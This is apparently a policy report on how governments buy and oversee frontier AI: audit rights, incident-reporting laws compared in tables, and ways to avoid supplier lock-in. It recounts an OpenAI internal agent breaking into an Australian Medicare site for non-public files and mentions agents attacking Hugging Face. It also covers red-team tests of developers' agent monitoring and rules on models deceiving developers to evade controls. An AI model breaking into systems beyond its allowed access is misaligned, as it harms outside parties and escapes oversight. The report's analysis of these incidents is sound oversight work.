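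Random assignment would be hard to copy, because there are few frontier developers and few organisations able to audit them. A government could instead keep a list of approved auditors, choose from it, and change the auditor every few years. The developer could object to an auditor only over security or a conflict of interest. All developers that sell to the government could pay auditors through a common fund, so that no auditor's income depends on pleasing one of them. Brundage and colleagues add that auditors should disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. They also propose a supervisory body that can withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies.

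The agency that uses the model shouldn't choose the auditor alone. A department in the middle of a military operation may not want to learn that its main model is unsafe, and a minister quarrelling with a developer may want an auditor who will find fault. Both problems could have arisen at the Pentagon in 2026. It is safer to give the choice to a body that neither uses the model nor answers to the official who signed the contract.

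### What the audit clause should settle

An agency should write these choices into the contract before the award. A clause such as "The government may audit the system" is too vague, because the vendor can satisfy it by handing over invoices. The clause should name each record, model version and group of staff that the auditor may consult, and set a deadline for access, such as ten working days after a request. It should also let the auditor choose the sample and the test questions.

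The clause should also limit redactions to narrow categories agreed in advance, and entitle the auditor to report what it couldn't see. Apollo and Transluce secured a right to explain publicly how restrictions affected their work. Such a right places little burden on a developer with nothing to hide, and it helps readers judge how much weight to give a favourable report.

For a practices review, the agency can accept a recent report from an approved auditor instead of ordering a new one, so the developer doesn't have to answer the same questions for twenty agencies. A small vendor can't promise access to a developer's offices, so its contract should require it only to pass on the developer's latest report and any test results the developer has agreed to share.

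### Trade secrets

Developers object that an auditor could leak what makes their models valuable. In October 2026, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared exposing trade secrets. Details about training can be both commercially valuable and necessary for judging a risk, so an audit can't simply leave them out.

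Evaluators can also be hacked. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key to publicly available models, and in the other they searched its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but an organisation with access to several developers is an attractive target.

These risks are reasons to control how auditors see the material. Companies already show secrets to financial auditors and potential buyers, as Brundage and colleagues point out. Auditors can read the most sensitive documents on the developer's premises, with access limited to part of the team. METR separates its team at Anthropic even from METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects. Anthropic still generally withholds the architecture of its models because the evaluators may also work for its competitors, but it says it will try to share such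 details when a question requires them. A government can accept that exception if the auditor may state publicly when the missing information affected its conclusions.

### Classified work

Audit rights are useful even for classified systems, because only part of the work involves secrets. A private auditor without a clearance can review how the developer trains its models and protects their weights without knowing what the Pentagon does with them. But inspectors with clearances, such as a department's inspector general, have to carry out the contract check, because the private auditor can't read the logs of an intelligence operation and the developer may not be allowed to see them either.

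Test results for the public version of a model don't fully apply to the version on a classified network, which may have different filters. A team with security clearance needs to repeat the important tests on the classified version. It can publish that it ran them, and whether the vendor met the agreed standard, without revealing the operation. One weakness is that officials are then checking a system their own government wants to keep using. The tests also hold only the supplier to account, so courts and legislators still have to decide whether the government's use of the model is lawful.

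### Too few auditors

The shortage of skilled people is the hardest objection to answer. Between mid-October and mid-November 2026, METR had six people at Anthropic, published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report and a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, and agreed to examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. A government that relied on METR for every review would depend on one auditor instead of a few developers. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects them to spend most of their time just keeping up with the documents.

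Small teams can still find serious problems. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its own AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. In October, two people did the same at OpenAI with a similar result. Krell accepts that two auditors will find real faults in the areas they have time to reach, but he worries that readers will assume the rest is sound. An agency makes the same mistake when it reads 150 clean sessions and concludes that there were no breaches.

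METR announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. Training auditors takes longer than raising money, and Brundage and colleagues warn that the supply of auditors has to grow fast without a loss of quality. Until it does, requiring a full practices review before any agency uses a model would leave agencies waiting for auditors while everyone else used the model. An agency can avoid most of that delay by requiring advance reviews only for systems whose failure could kill people or expose state secrets. It can start using other systems after its own tests and give the developer a deadline, perhaps a year away, to produce an independent report.

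## Setting duties to report incidents and changes

Between audits, a government often learns of a failure only if the firm tells it. The benefits agency can notice that its summaries have got worse, but it cannot see a training run in which an unreleased model breaks into someone else's computers. A reporting duty requires the firm to disclose such incidents, meaning events in which a model or its operator causes, or nearly causes, a kind of harm listed in the rule.

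### Five choices in drafting the duty

Whoever drafts a reporting duty has to decide what triggers a report, when the reporting period starts and how long it lasts, who receives the report, and what the recipient must do with it.

If vendors have to report only narrowly defined incidents, such as deaths, the government receives few reports but doesn't learn about near misses, which can reveal a problem before it causes serious harm. If they have to report "any malfunction", they would have to report every wrong answer.

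Most rules start the clock for reporting an incident when the firm discovers it. If the clock started when the incident happened, a firm could break the rule before it knew anything was wrong. If it started only once the firm had confirmed what happened, the firm could investigate for weeks without a deadline. But discovery could mean when an engineer sees an odd log entry on Monday or when a lawyer classifies it as a breach on Friday. A drafter can settle this by starting the clock when any employee has reasonable grounds to believe that an incident has occurred.

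A short deadline gives the government early notice of an incident, but it works only if the firm may send a partial report and correct it later. After three days, a firm can usually name the system affected but not the cause.

Incident reports should go to someone who can act on them. An agency whose data is at risk needs to hear directly from the firm, while a central office can spot the same fault at several agencies. Whoever receives a report should also have duties, such as acknowledging it, warning others who may be affected, and telling the public when it is safe to do so.

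### Four rules compared

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, was the first of two state laws on frontier developers. The second was New York's RAISE Act. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), by the law firm Wiley. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it sets out how a developer can meet the AI Act's binding duty to report serious incidents. The table compares these three with the GSA's clause for federal contracts.

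| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU code of practice | US federal clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Developers above the same computing threshold | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Contractors supplying LLM systems through the GSA |
| Trigger | Catastrophic harm; death or injury from stolen weights or loss of control; some deception of the developer | "Critical safety incidents" | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights; serious cybersecurity breaches | Incidents affecting the LLM that may compromise government data |
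| Clock starts | Discovery | Determination that an incident occurred | Awareness that the model was involved | Discovery |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | 72 hours, then daily updates |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services; a suitable public authority for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Contracting officer |
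| Penalty | Up to $1 million per violation | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the code; fines under the AI Act | Contract remedies, such as termination |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | AI Act duty from August 2025, fines from August 2026 | 19 October 2026 |

California's Act is less strict than its short deadline for imminent danger suggests, because it defines a critical safety incident so narrowly. It defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped its developer's or user's control. A benefits tool wrongly rejecting thousands of claims wouldn't qualify. A developer must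 report an incident that caused no actual harm only if a model deceived the developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that materially increased catastrophic risk.

Two other provisions weaken SB 53 as a check on firms that work for government. Every frontier developer must report incidents, but the penalty applies only to "large" ones, with annual revenue above $500 million. The Act also does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a contract between a developer and a federal body. A secrecy term in a Pentagon agreement could therefore excuse a developer from telling California about an incident. That may be right for operational details, but the federal agency should then require the report in its own contract.

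Sources disagree about when New York's reporting deadline starts to run. Fisher Phillips' *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law* says it starts when the developer determines that an incident occurred, while Engadget's *Governor Hochul signs New York's AI safety act* says it starts when the incident occurs. Both describe the version signed in December 2025, before the final amendment. The law firm's reading is more plausible, since developers can't report incidents they don't yet know about, but it gives them a reason to delay determining whether one occurred. Legislators cut the fines, which were up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones in the bill passed in June 2025. The computing threshold in the table comes from eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing*.

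The EU code has the most detailed deadlines, and they are shortest where a quick response can still limit the damage. A signatory has two days to report serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a website that publishes statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another Australian health agency, it found a way into the Medicare site and retrieved both public and non-public files. The break-in took place between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States).

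OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after a review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The company began the review after its agents' attack on Hugging Face came to light. On 10 September, 83 days after the breach, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. The email described a "security vulnerability" that had let a model run instructions on the server without an account or password. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence that the model had accessed patient records or credentials.

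Jo Briskey, the Labor MP who chairs the parliamentary committee on AI, called the incident "utterly unacceptable" when OpenAI appeared before the committee on 6 October. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised and gave two reasons for the delay. OpenAI had wanted to understand the facts before speaking to those affected, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its staff had also seen the breach as a technical matter and looked for technical contacts, as KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports. Kwon said the company now thought it better to report with partial information, and he agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without the email.

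Kwon's first reason is common. Waiting for the facts protects a firm from raising a false alarm, but it leaves the victim's system vulnerable while the firm investigates. A deadline is meant to make firms report even if they are still investigating.

#### Would any of the four rules have helped?

None of the four would clearly have required OpenAI to tell Australia. The breach hurt nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, so it probably falls outside SB 53 unless the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that raised catastrophic risk. Even if it qualified, the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services. SB 53 lets that office pass reports to the state's legislature and governor, state agencies and the federal government, but doesn't mention foreign governments. New York's law wasn't yet in force. The EU code comes closest because it lists serious cybersecurity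 breaches, though it's doubtful that this one was serious enough. Reports under the code also go to European authorities.

The federal clause covers only the LLM used to perform a contract. An Australian version would not have covered the breach either, because the agent was an internal model that Services Australia wasn't using. A government that buys from a developer could write a wider contract term requiring the developer to report when any of its models, released or not, gains unauthorised access to any of that government's systems. But that term wouldn't bind a developer with no government contract, so a duty to report to victims belongs in legislation.

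Suppose Australia had had such a law, with no threshold of harm, and that OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August.

| Rule | Latest report | Days after the breach |
|---|---|---|
| No duty (what happened) | 10 September | 83 |
| 15 days from discovery | 27 August | 69 |
| 72 hours from discovery | 15 August | 57 |
| 72 hours from discovery, with a duty to check agents' logs every week | 29 June | 10 |

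A 72-hour deadline would have brought the report forward by 26 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach, which made up almost two-thirds of the delay. Only a duty to keep and review logs would have done that. The last row assumes that a weekly check would have caught the breach, which is optimistic given how many runs had to be searched.

In June, OpenAI already had the records in which it later found the breach, so requiring it to keep logs wouldn't have been enough. Kwon told the committee that the company now monitors models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if a model uses the internet in a way it shouldn't. He said this let OpenAI tell the New South Wales government about another breach within 48 hours. This is one case, reported by the firm while it was under intense public pressure, but it suggests much faster detection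 is feasible.

Reviewing agents' activity after the fact is expensive. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day on its review, with about 7,000 dedicated processors searching around 50 petabytes of data. At that rate, 30 days would cost more than $15 million. The review goes back to November 2025, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. Monitoring each run as it happens also costs money, and OpenAI hasn't given a figure for comparison. However, monitoring could stop an agent before it reached the next website.

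Existing rules only partly require such monitoring. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Memo Sets Data Safeguarding Rules for Contractor LLMs* (2026) notes that the federal clause makes contractors set up audit logging. This applies to systems that process government data, not to a developer's training runs. SB 53 makes large developers publish a framework describing how they identify critical safety incidents, and fines them if they don't follow it. A developer that promises real-time monitoring in its framework must therefore provide it, but it can choose not to make that promise.

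#### The government's own delay

OpenAI sent its email to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Services Australia's staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, in a "daily sweep", and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute did not hear about it until nine days after the email was sent. If a law had forced OpenAI to report in August, the report would have gone to the same inbox.

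This part of the delay is the easiest to fix. Services Australia already had a 24-hour security operations centre, and a developer could report straight to it. The law could name that centre, require it to acknowledge a report within a few hours, and give it a day to inform the national coordinator. The government should also agree with the firm on when each will speak publicly, since the documents tabled in parliament show staff worrying that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready.

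American rules largely leave open what the government must do after it receives a report. California's Office of Emergency Services must review developers' reports and, from 2027, publish an anonymised summary each year, but SB 53 sets no deadline for the review and doesn't require the office to warn anyone. A state that requires a report within 72 hours should be able to say what it will do in the three days after receiving it.

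Voluntary commitments don't fill the gap. On 29 September, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord under which the firms should ensure that their models don't hack other systems. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes internal and external checks whose results go to a committee of each company's board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirement.

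### Planned changes and capability findings

Incident reports cover what has already gone wrong. A government that depends on a model also needs to know about changes that could cause problems, and about dangerous abilities that a developer has found but nobody has yet misused.

The buyer's contract is usually the better way to require notice of changes, because only the buyer knows which of its tasks a change might upset. The federal clause does this with its notice periods. SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report on a new or substantially modified frontier model before or when it releases the model, so an agency might learn of a new version on the day its staff start using it.

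Capability findings concern everyone, so a law suits them better. Suppose a developer's tests show in March that an unreleased model can break into hospital networks, and the developer plans to release it in September. A government that learns this in March has six months to repair hospitals' defences. If it learns only at release, attackers may find out at the same time. The developer's staff may also be using the model before release, and the Medicare breach shows that an internal model can cause trouble for outsiders.

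SB 53 partly does this. Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of frontier models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. A finding made just after one summary could therefore wait three months for the next. The duty also covers only assessments the developer has carried out and risks that meet the Act's high threshold.

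A better rule would require a report when a developer finds a dangerous capability. Large developers already have to define thresholds for such capabilities in their published frameworks. The state could require them to give notice within, say, seven days of concluding that a model has reached a threshold, or that they can't rule this out. Developers have to make this judgement anyway, so reporting it would add little work. They might set their thresholds higher to avoid reporting, which is a reason for an outside auditor to review the thresholds.

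Who receives the report also matters more for capability findings than for changes. A contracting officer can do little with a report that a model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, but a government testing body could check the claim and a cybersecurity agency could warn the hospitals. Both would have to keep the details secret, because an attacker could learn from them which model to steal.

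### What reporting costs, and how to limit it

#### Duplicate reports

Suppose a developer discovers on 1 March 2027 that one of its models has escaped its control, injured someone and exposed the data of a federal agency and of customers in Europe. It would have to report to the agency and to New York by 4 March, to the EU's AI Office by 6 March if this was a serious cybersecurity breach, and to California by 16 March. Each rule has its own definitions, so the developer's lawyers would have to assess the same incident four times in the week when its engineers most need their help to establish what happened.

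The Coalition for Government Procurement (2026), a contractors' association, warned the GSA that unnecessarily burdensome terms can drive companies out of the government market. Its members sell to the government and prefer fewer duties, but the warning is reasonable for small vendors. For illustration, a report that takes 40 hours of staff time at $150 an hour costs $6,000, and sending different versions to four authorities might cost $24,000. A small vendor with several minor incidents a year would bear that cost each time.

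The usual remedy is one form that several authorities accept. California's form requires only the date, why the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of the model. Other authorities could use the same first page and add their own questions later. According to Mondaq, the GSA already reuses some vendors' security reports in this way if they contain substantially the same information as its own clause requires.

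SB 53 has a similar provision. California may designate a federal rule as equivalent to its own, and a developer that chooses to follow the federal rule then complies with both. Breaking the federal rule would count as breaking California's, so the state could still punish violations without requiring separate paperwork. But the provision covers only federal rules, so a report to New York wouldn't meet California's requirement, even though it would arrive twelve days earlier.

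#### Trivial reports

Firms that fear a penalty may report everything, which can cause the office receiving the reports to miss serious cases. If an office receives 200 reports in a week, two of them serious, and investigates ten at random, it has only about a one in ten chance of picking at least one of the serious cases.

The GSA dealt with this by narrowing its reporting trigger. Its June draft covered any incident affecting a contractor or third party that handled government data, which could have included a break-in that never reached the data. The final clause requires a possible effect on the data's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The narrower clause reduces reporting work, but the agency will not hear about a weakness at a supplier that attackers might use against it next. A drafter could keep that information by requiring reports of serious incidents within 72 hours and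 a short monthly list of the rest.

#### Leaks of security details

A report may describe a flaw that nobody has fixed yet. OpenAI's email explained in general terms how its model had got the server to follow instructions, and ABC News later obtained a copy. The first notice should therefore identify the affected system and indicate the urgency, and the technical details should go through a secure channel.

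California exempts incident reports from its public records law and restricts reports on internal use to staff who need them. Confidentiality encourages firms to write frankly, but it can hide a firm's record from the public and from other buyers. California's summaries will be anonymised, so an agency won't be able to use them to choose between two suppliers. Publishing a yearly count of incidents for each developer would reduce this problem without revealing how any attack worked.

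#### Firms that avoid looking

If the deadline for reporting an incident runs from when a firm discovers it, the firm has a reason not to look for incidents. OpenAI searched its records, found the breach and had to apologise to a parliament. A competitor that never searched would have had nothing to report. Anthropic searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and told the committee it had found no Australian cases, but outsiders can't tell from this how good the search was.

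A monitoring duty reduces a firm's incentive not to look for incidents, because failing to look becomes a breach. Protecting firms that report promptly and in good faith reduces it further. The state could promise not to fine a firm for an incident it reports on time, or for honest mistakes in the first report, while leaving victims free to sue. The protection should lapse if the firm hid facts or let the same fault happen again.

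Employees who report problems are a further safeguard. Under SB 53, developers may not punish staff who work on critical safety risks if they tell the state's Attorney General about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer who knows that the firm has stopped checking its logs can therefore report this, provided that the lapse breaks the firm's published framework or creates a danger serious enough to meet the Act's test.

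#### Evidence from aviation

The best evidence for protecting those who report comes from aviation. In 2001, Denmark changed its law so that air traffic controllers who promptly reported their own mistakes would generally escape punishment and their reports would be confidential. The law also made failing to report an offence. Reports to Denmark's air traffic control provider rose from about 15 a year to more than 900 in the first year. The law changed several things together, so the increase may not be due to protection alone, and more reports don't prove that flying became safer. Protection may also have a stronger effect on a controller afraid of losing a job than on a company afraid of losing customers.

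There is little comparable evidence for AI. California's first annual summary, due from January 2027, will count the incidents its office has reviewed, but not those that developers missed or kept to themselves. To estimate how many incidents went unreported, a government would need auditors to search a sample of developers' logs and compare their findings with the firms' reports.

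## Keeping other suppliers available

An agency that receives a worrying incident report can press the developer for changes only if it could move its work elsewhere. Four measures make this possible: workflows that run on more than one model, a second supplier with security approval, an open-weight model the state runs itself, and staff who can test and integrate models. The table gives illustrative costs for one large agency and rough times that assume the agency has prepared.

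| Measure | Yearly cost | Time to take over | Capability lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portable workflows, rehearsed yearly | $0.8 million | Replaces no model, but cuts rebuilding from months to weeks | Features that only one developer offers |
| Second accredited supplier | $5 million, including portable workflows | Days for rehearsed work | The gap between two frontier models |
| Open-weight model run by the state | $2.5 million | Days if it is already running, months if not | Little on easy tasks, possibly everything on the hardest |
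| In-house team of 12 | $3 million | Replaces no model; hiring may take a year | None directly |

### Portable workflows and rehearsed migrations

The GSA's clause entitles an agency to export its data, but moving the data is usually a small part of the cost of switching suppliers. Cloud companies often charge "egress fees" when a customer takes data out, and Eyre's *Promoting Competition in Federal AI Procurement* proposes that federal contracts ban these fees. At an illustrative five cents a gigabyte, moving a million gigabytes would cost $50,000, compared with the $40 million switching cost in the earlier example. A ban is worth having, but the agency would save far more by making its prompts and workflows easier to move.

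To keep other suppliers available, an agency keeps its prompts, workflows and test cases in its own files. It also sends every request through its own software, often called a gateway, which passes the request to the model the agency has chosen. Changing supplier then means changing one connection instead of every program that uses the model. A prompt that works well on one model can still work badly on another, so the agency has to test its work on both.

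An agency can test a switch to another model by rehearsing it. For example, some staff could do their real work on the other model for two weeks while a small team counts errors and lost hours, corrects the prompts and tries again. If 20 people spend four weeks preparing and running the rehearsal, at $100 an hour each, it costs $320,000. Two engineers to maintain the gateway might cost another $500,000 a year. The rehearsal also gives the agency a measured switching cost to use in negotiations. It should include the systems that would be hardest to move, because a successful test on routine letters is little evidence that those systems could be moved.

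An agency that uses only features common to both models can switch between them more easily, but it gives up whatever one developer does better, such as tools for building agents. It makes sense to use such a feature when it saves more than it adds to the cost of switching, and to record that choice. Eyre proposes that agencies assess the risk of lock-in before any major award, alongside the risks to safety and ethics.

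### A second accredited supplier

The Pentagon adopted this approach after its break with Anthropic. Federal News Network's *The Pentagon is rewriting how it buys AI* (2026), a commentary from June, names eight firms as the Pentagon's new suppliers. They can't all replace one another, since by its account OpenAI and Google provide frontier models, the start-up Reflection provides open-weight models, and the others mainly provide chips, connectivity or cloud services. The commentary welcomes the change but accepts that it makes integration harder.

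On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the defence and intelligence agencies to review their purchasing so that they could quickly bring in leading models "from multiple vendors". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, report that the agencies had 120 days, until 3 October.

A backup supplier should be able to keep working when the main one can't. Two models that run in the same cloud may fail together. Eyre also points to the close ties between cloud companies and developers, such as Microsoft with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, and proposes terms that forbid a cloud company to favor its own products over a competitor's. The agency should also reserve enough computing capacity with the backup supplier for it to take over the essential work, since a supplier with security approval but no spare capacity could not start helping for weeks.

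#### When the second supplier pays for itself

In the earlier example, portable workflows and a second supplier cut the agency's cost of leaving from $70 million to $19 million, a saving of $51 million. If these preparations cost $5 million a year, they are worth paying for when the chance of having to leave in any given year is above 5 ÷ 51, or about 10 per cent.

The $5 million has to pay for both a second supplier and workflows that are easier to move. If it pays only for the second supplier, leaving still costs $49 million. The saving then falls to $21 million, and the yearly chance of leaving would have to exceed 24 per cent to justify the spending.

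Project Maven, the Pentagon programme behind the Maven Smart System, gives some idea of how often an agency loses a supplier. Google was its main industry partner when it began in 2017 but withdrew a year later, after thousands of employees protested (Toh and Mullins, 2026, *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem*). Maven then had to move off Claude in 2026. Two losses in nine years is about 22 per cent a year, well above the break-even point. But two events are too few for a reliable rate, and a benefits office is less likely than a targeting programme to lose a supplier over moral objections.

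The calculation also leaves out the better terms an agency can get without leaving its supplier. If the yearly chance of leaving is only 5 per cent, the expected saving is about $2.5 million a year, which leaves roughly $7.4 million of the cost uncovered over a three-year contract. The agency valued its audit right at $30 million, so the preparation still pays for itself if it raises the chance of winning that right by about 25 percentage points.

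This benefit depends on the other supplier offering better terms. If every frontier developer refuses audits, switching suppliers won't get the agency an audit. It would then need legislation, or a model it can run without any developer's consent.

#### When splitting the work raises the price

*Second Sourcing and the Experience Curve* (1987), by the economists James Anton and Dennis Yao, models a defence buyer that contracts with a system's developer and later lets another firm bid for the remaining production. The developer's costs fall with experience, but the buyer can't see by how much. Without a competitor, the developer can keep much of the saving as profit. A competitor puts pressure on the developer's price even if the competitor has higher costs and never wins an order. If the competitor wins, the buyer loses the benefit of the developer's experience. In AI, much of that experience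 is what the developer's engineers know about the agency's work.

Dividing the work between two suppliers is a different policy, and it can cost the buyer more. Anton and Yao explain why in *Split Awards, Procurement, and Innovation* (1989). To simplify, suppose each supplier would spend $10 million to do all the work but $4.5 million to do half, perhaps because the full order would strain its computing capacity. If only one can win, they undercut each other until the price is about $10 million.

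Now suppose the buyer may split the order. Each supplier can ask $11 million for all the work and $5.5 million for half. The buyer splits it and pays $11 million in total, and each supplier makes a $1 million profit. Neither has a reason to undercut the other, because a supplier that took the whole order for slightly less than $11 million would make slightly less than $1 million. Splitting reduces the suppliers' combined costs to $9 million, yet the buyer pays $1 million more than it would have paid a single winner.

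Anton and Yao show that higher profits can encourage suppliers to invest in lowering their costs before they bid, so higher profits aren't always bad for the buyer. But an agency shouldn't promise two developers half the work each, since neither would then need to offer a low price. It could guarantee the backup supplier perhaps a tenth, enough to keep its engineers familiar with the systems, and make both compete for the rest. It should also keep the right to give all the remaining work to one of them.

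### An open-weight model the state runs itself

Once an agency has downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't take them back, even if it stops serving the model from its own computers. The agency can keep using the weights within the licence and can test the model without asking anyone for access. In his June memorandum, Trump told national security agencies to adapt open-source technology as well as commercial products, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026).

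The main expense is keeping the model ready. Ten servers at an illustrative $400,000 each, replaced every four years, would cost $1 million a year, and six engineers at $250,000 each would add $1.5 million. Agencies would pay most of this even if nobody used the model, so several would do better to share one installation. If the system were already approved and running, agencies could move work to it within days, provided they had rehearsed the move. An agency starting from nothing would first have to buy servers, hire engineers and get security approval.

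The research institute Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail closed ones by about four months. That figure is an average across many tests, so it may not reflect the gap on an agency's own task. If closed models learned to summarise medical files well two years ago, an open model may now do it equally well, and the agency would lose nothing by using it. But if only the newest closed model can find a certain kind of flaw in hospital software, an open model may miss every such flaw until it catches up.

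The lag also grows if nobody updates the fallback. A model that was four months behind when the agency installed it will be about 16 months behind a year later, if closed models keep improving at the same pace. Regular updates prevent this but require new tests and approvals.

Some governments can't use the best open model. The US defence act for 2026 bars the Pentagon and its contractors from using AI from companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, though it allows case-by-case waivers, according to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity*. Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the Pentagon's lag may be longer than Epoch AI's estimate.

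An agency that hires a contractor to run the model may also find that the GSA's AI clause rules out open-source models. Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* that Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms that criticised the June draft, and that one of the industry's complaints was that it might exclude open-source AI. The final clause made only a narrow exception. An agency whose own staff run the model avoids this difficulty because it has no vendor for the clause to bind.

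An open-weight model also has no vendor to hold to account, so the agency must find the model's faults, add safeguards and answer for mistakes. Federal News Network argues that open-weight models let the government test for bias and enforce its rules for the use of force. Published weights do make testing easier, but they don't show what data the developer used in training, and testers still can't always explain why a model gives a particular answer.

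### Staff who can test and integrate

All three alternatives require government staff who can compare models, rewrite prompts and connect software. An agency without such staff has to ask its contractor whether it can feasibly leave that contractor. Palantir's engineers did much of the work of moving Maven off Claude, so the Pentagon needed one supplier's help to drop another.

Toh and Mullins think the United States gave up this kind of expertise over several decades. From the late 1970s, the government increasingly left private firms to develop military technology, expecting competition to make it cheaper and faster. After the Cold War, defence firms merged into a few dominant ones and costs did not fall. Toh and Mullins want the government to rebuild its own expertise and accept the initial expense and inefficiency, though they still expect it to buy commercial technology.

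Governments trying to keep other suppliers available would begin with the systems that hold and organise data. Public money paid to develop the Maven Smart System, but Palantir owns it and licenses it to the military. The Pentagon can change the AI model inside Maven, but it would still depend on Palantir just as much. An agency that builds or owns its data systems can replace both the model and the software around it.

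An in-house team of twelve specialists at $250,000 each would cost $3 million a year. An agency can't assemble such a team during a dispute, and it may struggle to match what AI firms pay. Tools built in-house may also be worse than commercial ones, so a small team would do better to work on tests, data and integration than on training a frontier model. Small agencies could share a central team if it had time for them in an emergency.

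### Offers of a dollar or less

A very low price can increase dependence faster than these measures reduce it. In August 2025 the GSA announced deals giving federal agencies access to OpenAI's and Anthropic's tools for $1 each. Google then offered Gemini for 47 cents, and xAI offered Grok for 42 cents. In *Discount AI Brings Premium Risks To Public Procurement*, Edwards (2025) warned that agencies might adopt the tools faster and more widely, and come to rely on a few firms.

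When the low-price offer ends, the agency still relies on the workflows its staff have built, which exposes it to hold-up. In the earlier example, the supplier could then charge about $23 million a year more than a competitor for three years, or only about $6 million a year more if the agency had prepared to leave.

Microsoft made a similar offer in 2021, after hackers had broken into federal agencies through tampered software from SolarWinds. It promised the government $150 million in security services. It also gave agencies free upgrades to its more expensive security products for a limited period and sent consultants to install them. When the period ended, an agency had to start paying or replace software its staff already used. Former Microsoft employees told the news organisation ProPublica in 2024 that the company had intended the offer to tie agencies to its products and push out competitors.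 Microsoft replied that its only goal had been to meet an urgent government request for better security, but an offer that improves security can still make the customer more dependent on the supplier.

Cheap offers can also help a buyer. Four developers charge a dollar or less, so an agency could try all their models on the same work for very little money. To benefit, it should accept at least two offers and get the renewal price in writing before its staff build anything. It could also require each important workflow to pass a test on a second model. But a nearly free contract also leaves the agency without a meaningful payment to withhold if the supplier fails to deliver the evidence it promised.

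### What Congress has done

Congress has encouraged agencies to avoid dependence on suppliers but has mostly left the decision to the agencies. Section 6602 of the National Defense Authorization Act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, covers the intelligence agencies. It directs their chief information officer to write model contract terms that protect data rights, "minimize dependency on proprietary information" and encourage competition, including by preferring products that work with other suppliers' systems. The terms are only "for consideration" by the heads of the agencies (AGORA, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6602*, 2025). The section sets no deadline for writing them.

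In *The Good, Bad and Really Weird AI Provisions*, Toh (2025) doubts that agencies will insist on optional terms, but thinks stronger rights to data and software would make it easier to leave a vendor that performs badly. WilmerHale expects the terms to influence contracts even though they aren't mandatory. An agency with only one possible supplier will find it hardest to insist on the terms.

Section 6602 also directs the intelligence agencies to adopt policies for sharing code, models and weights where they rely on common systems. This could let agencies split the cost of an open-weight fallback, although an agency can share a model it bought only if its contract allows it.

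The Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act would go further by making some conditions compulsory for the Pentagon. Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Eric Schmitt, a Republican, reintroduced it on 15 May 2025 with support from both parties in the House, according to *Warren, Schmitt Renew Bipartisan Fight for More Competition* (2025), from Warren's office. An April 2025 draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Protecting AI and Cloud Competition in Defense Act of 2025* (2025), would require the Pentagon to award every contract for cloud services, data infrastructure or large AI models competitively. The government would have exclusive rights to use its own data, and the Pentagon would have to favour technology that works across several clouds unless that was infeasible or would substantially endanger national security.

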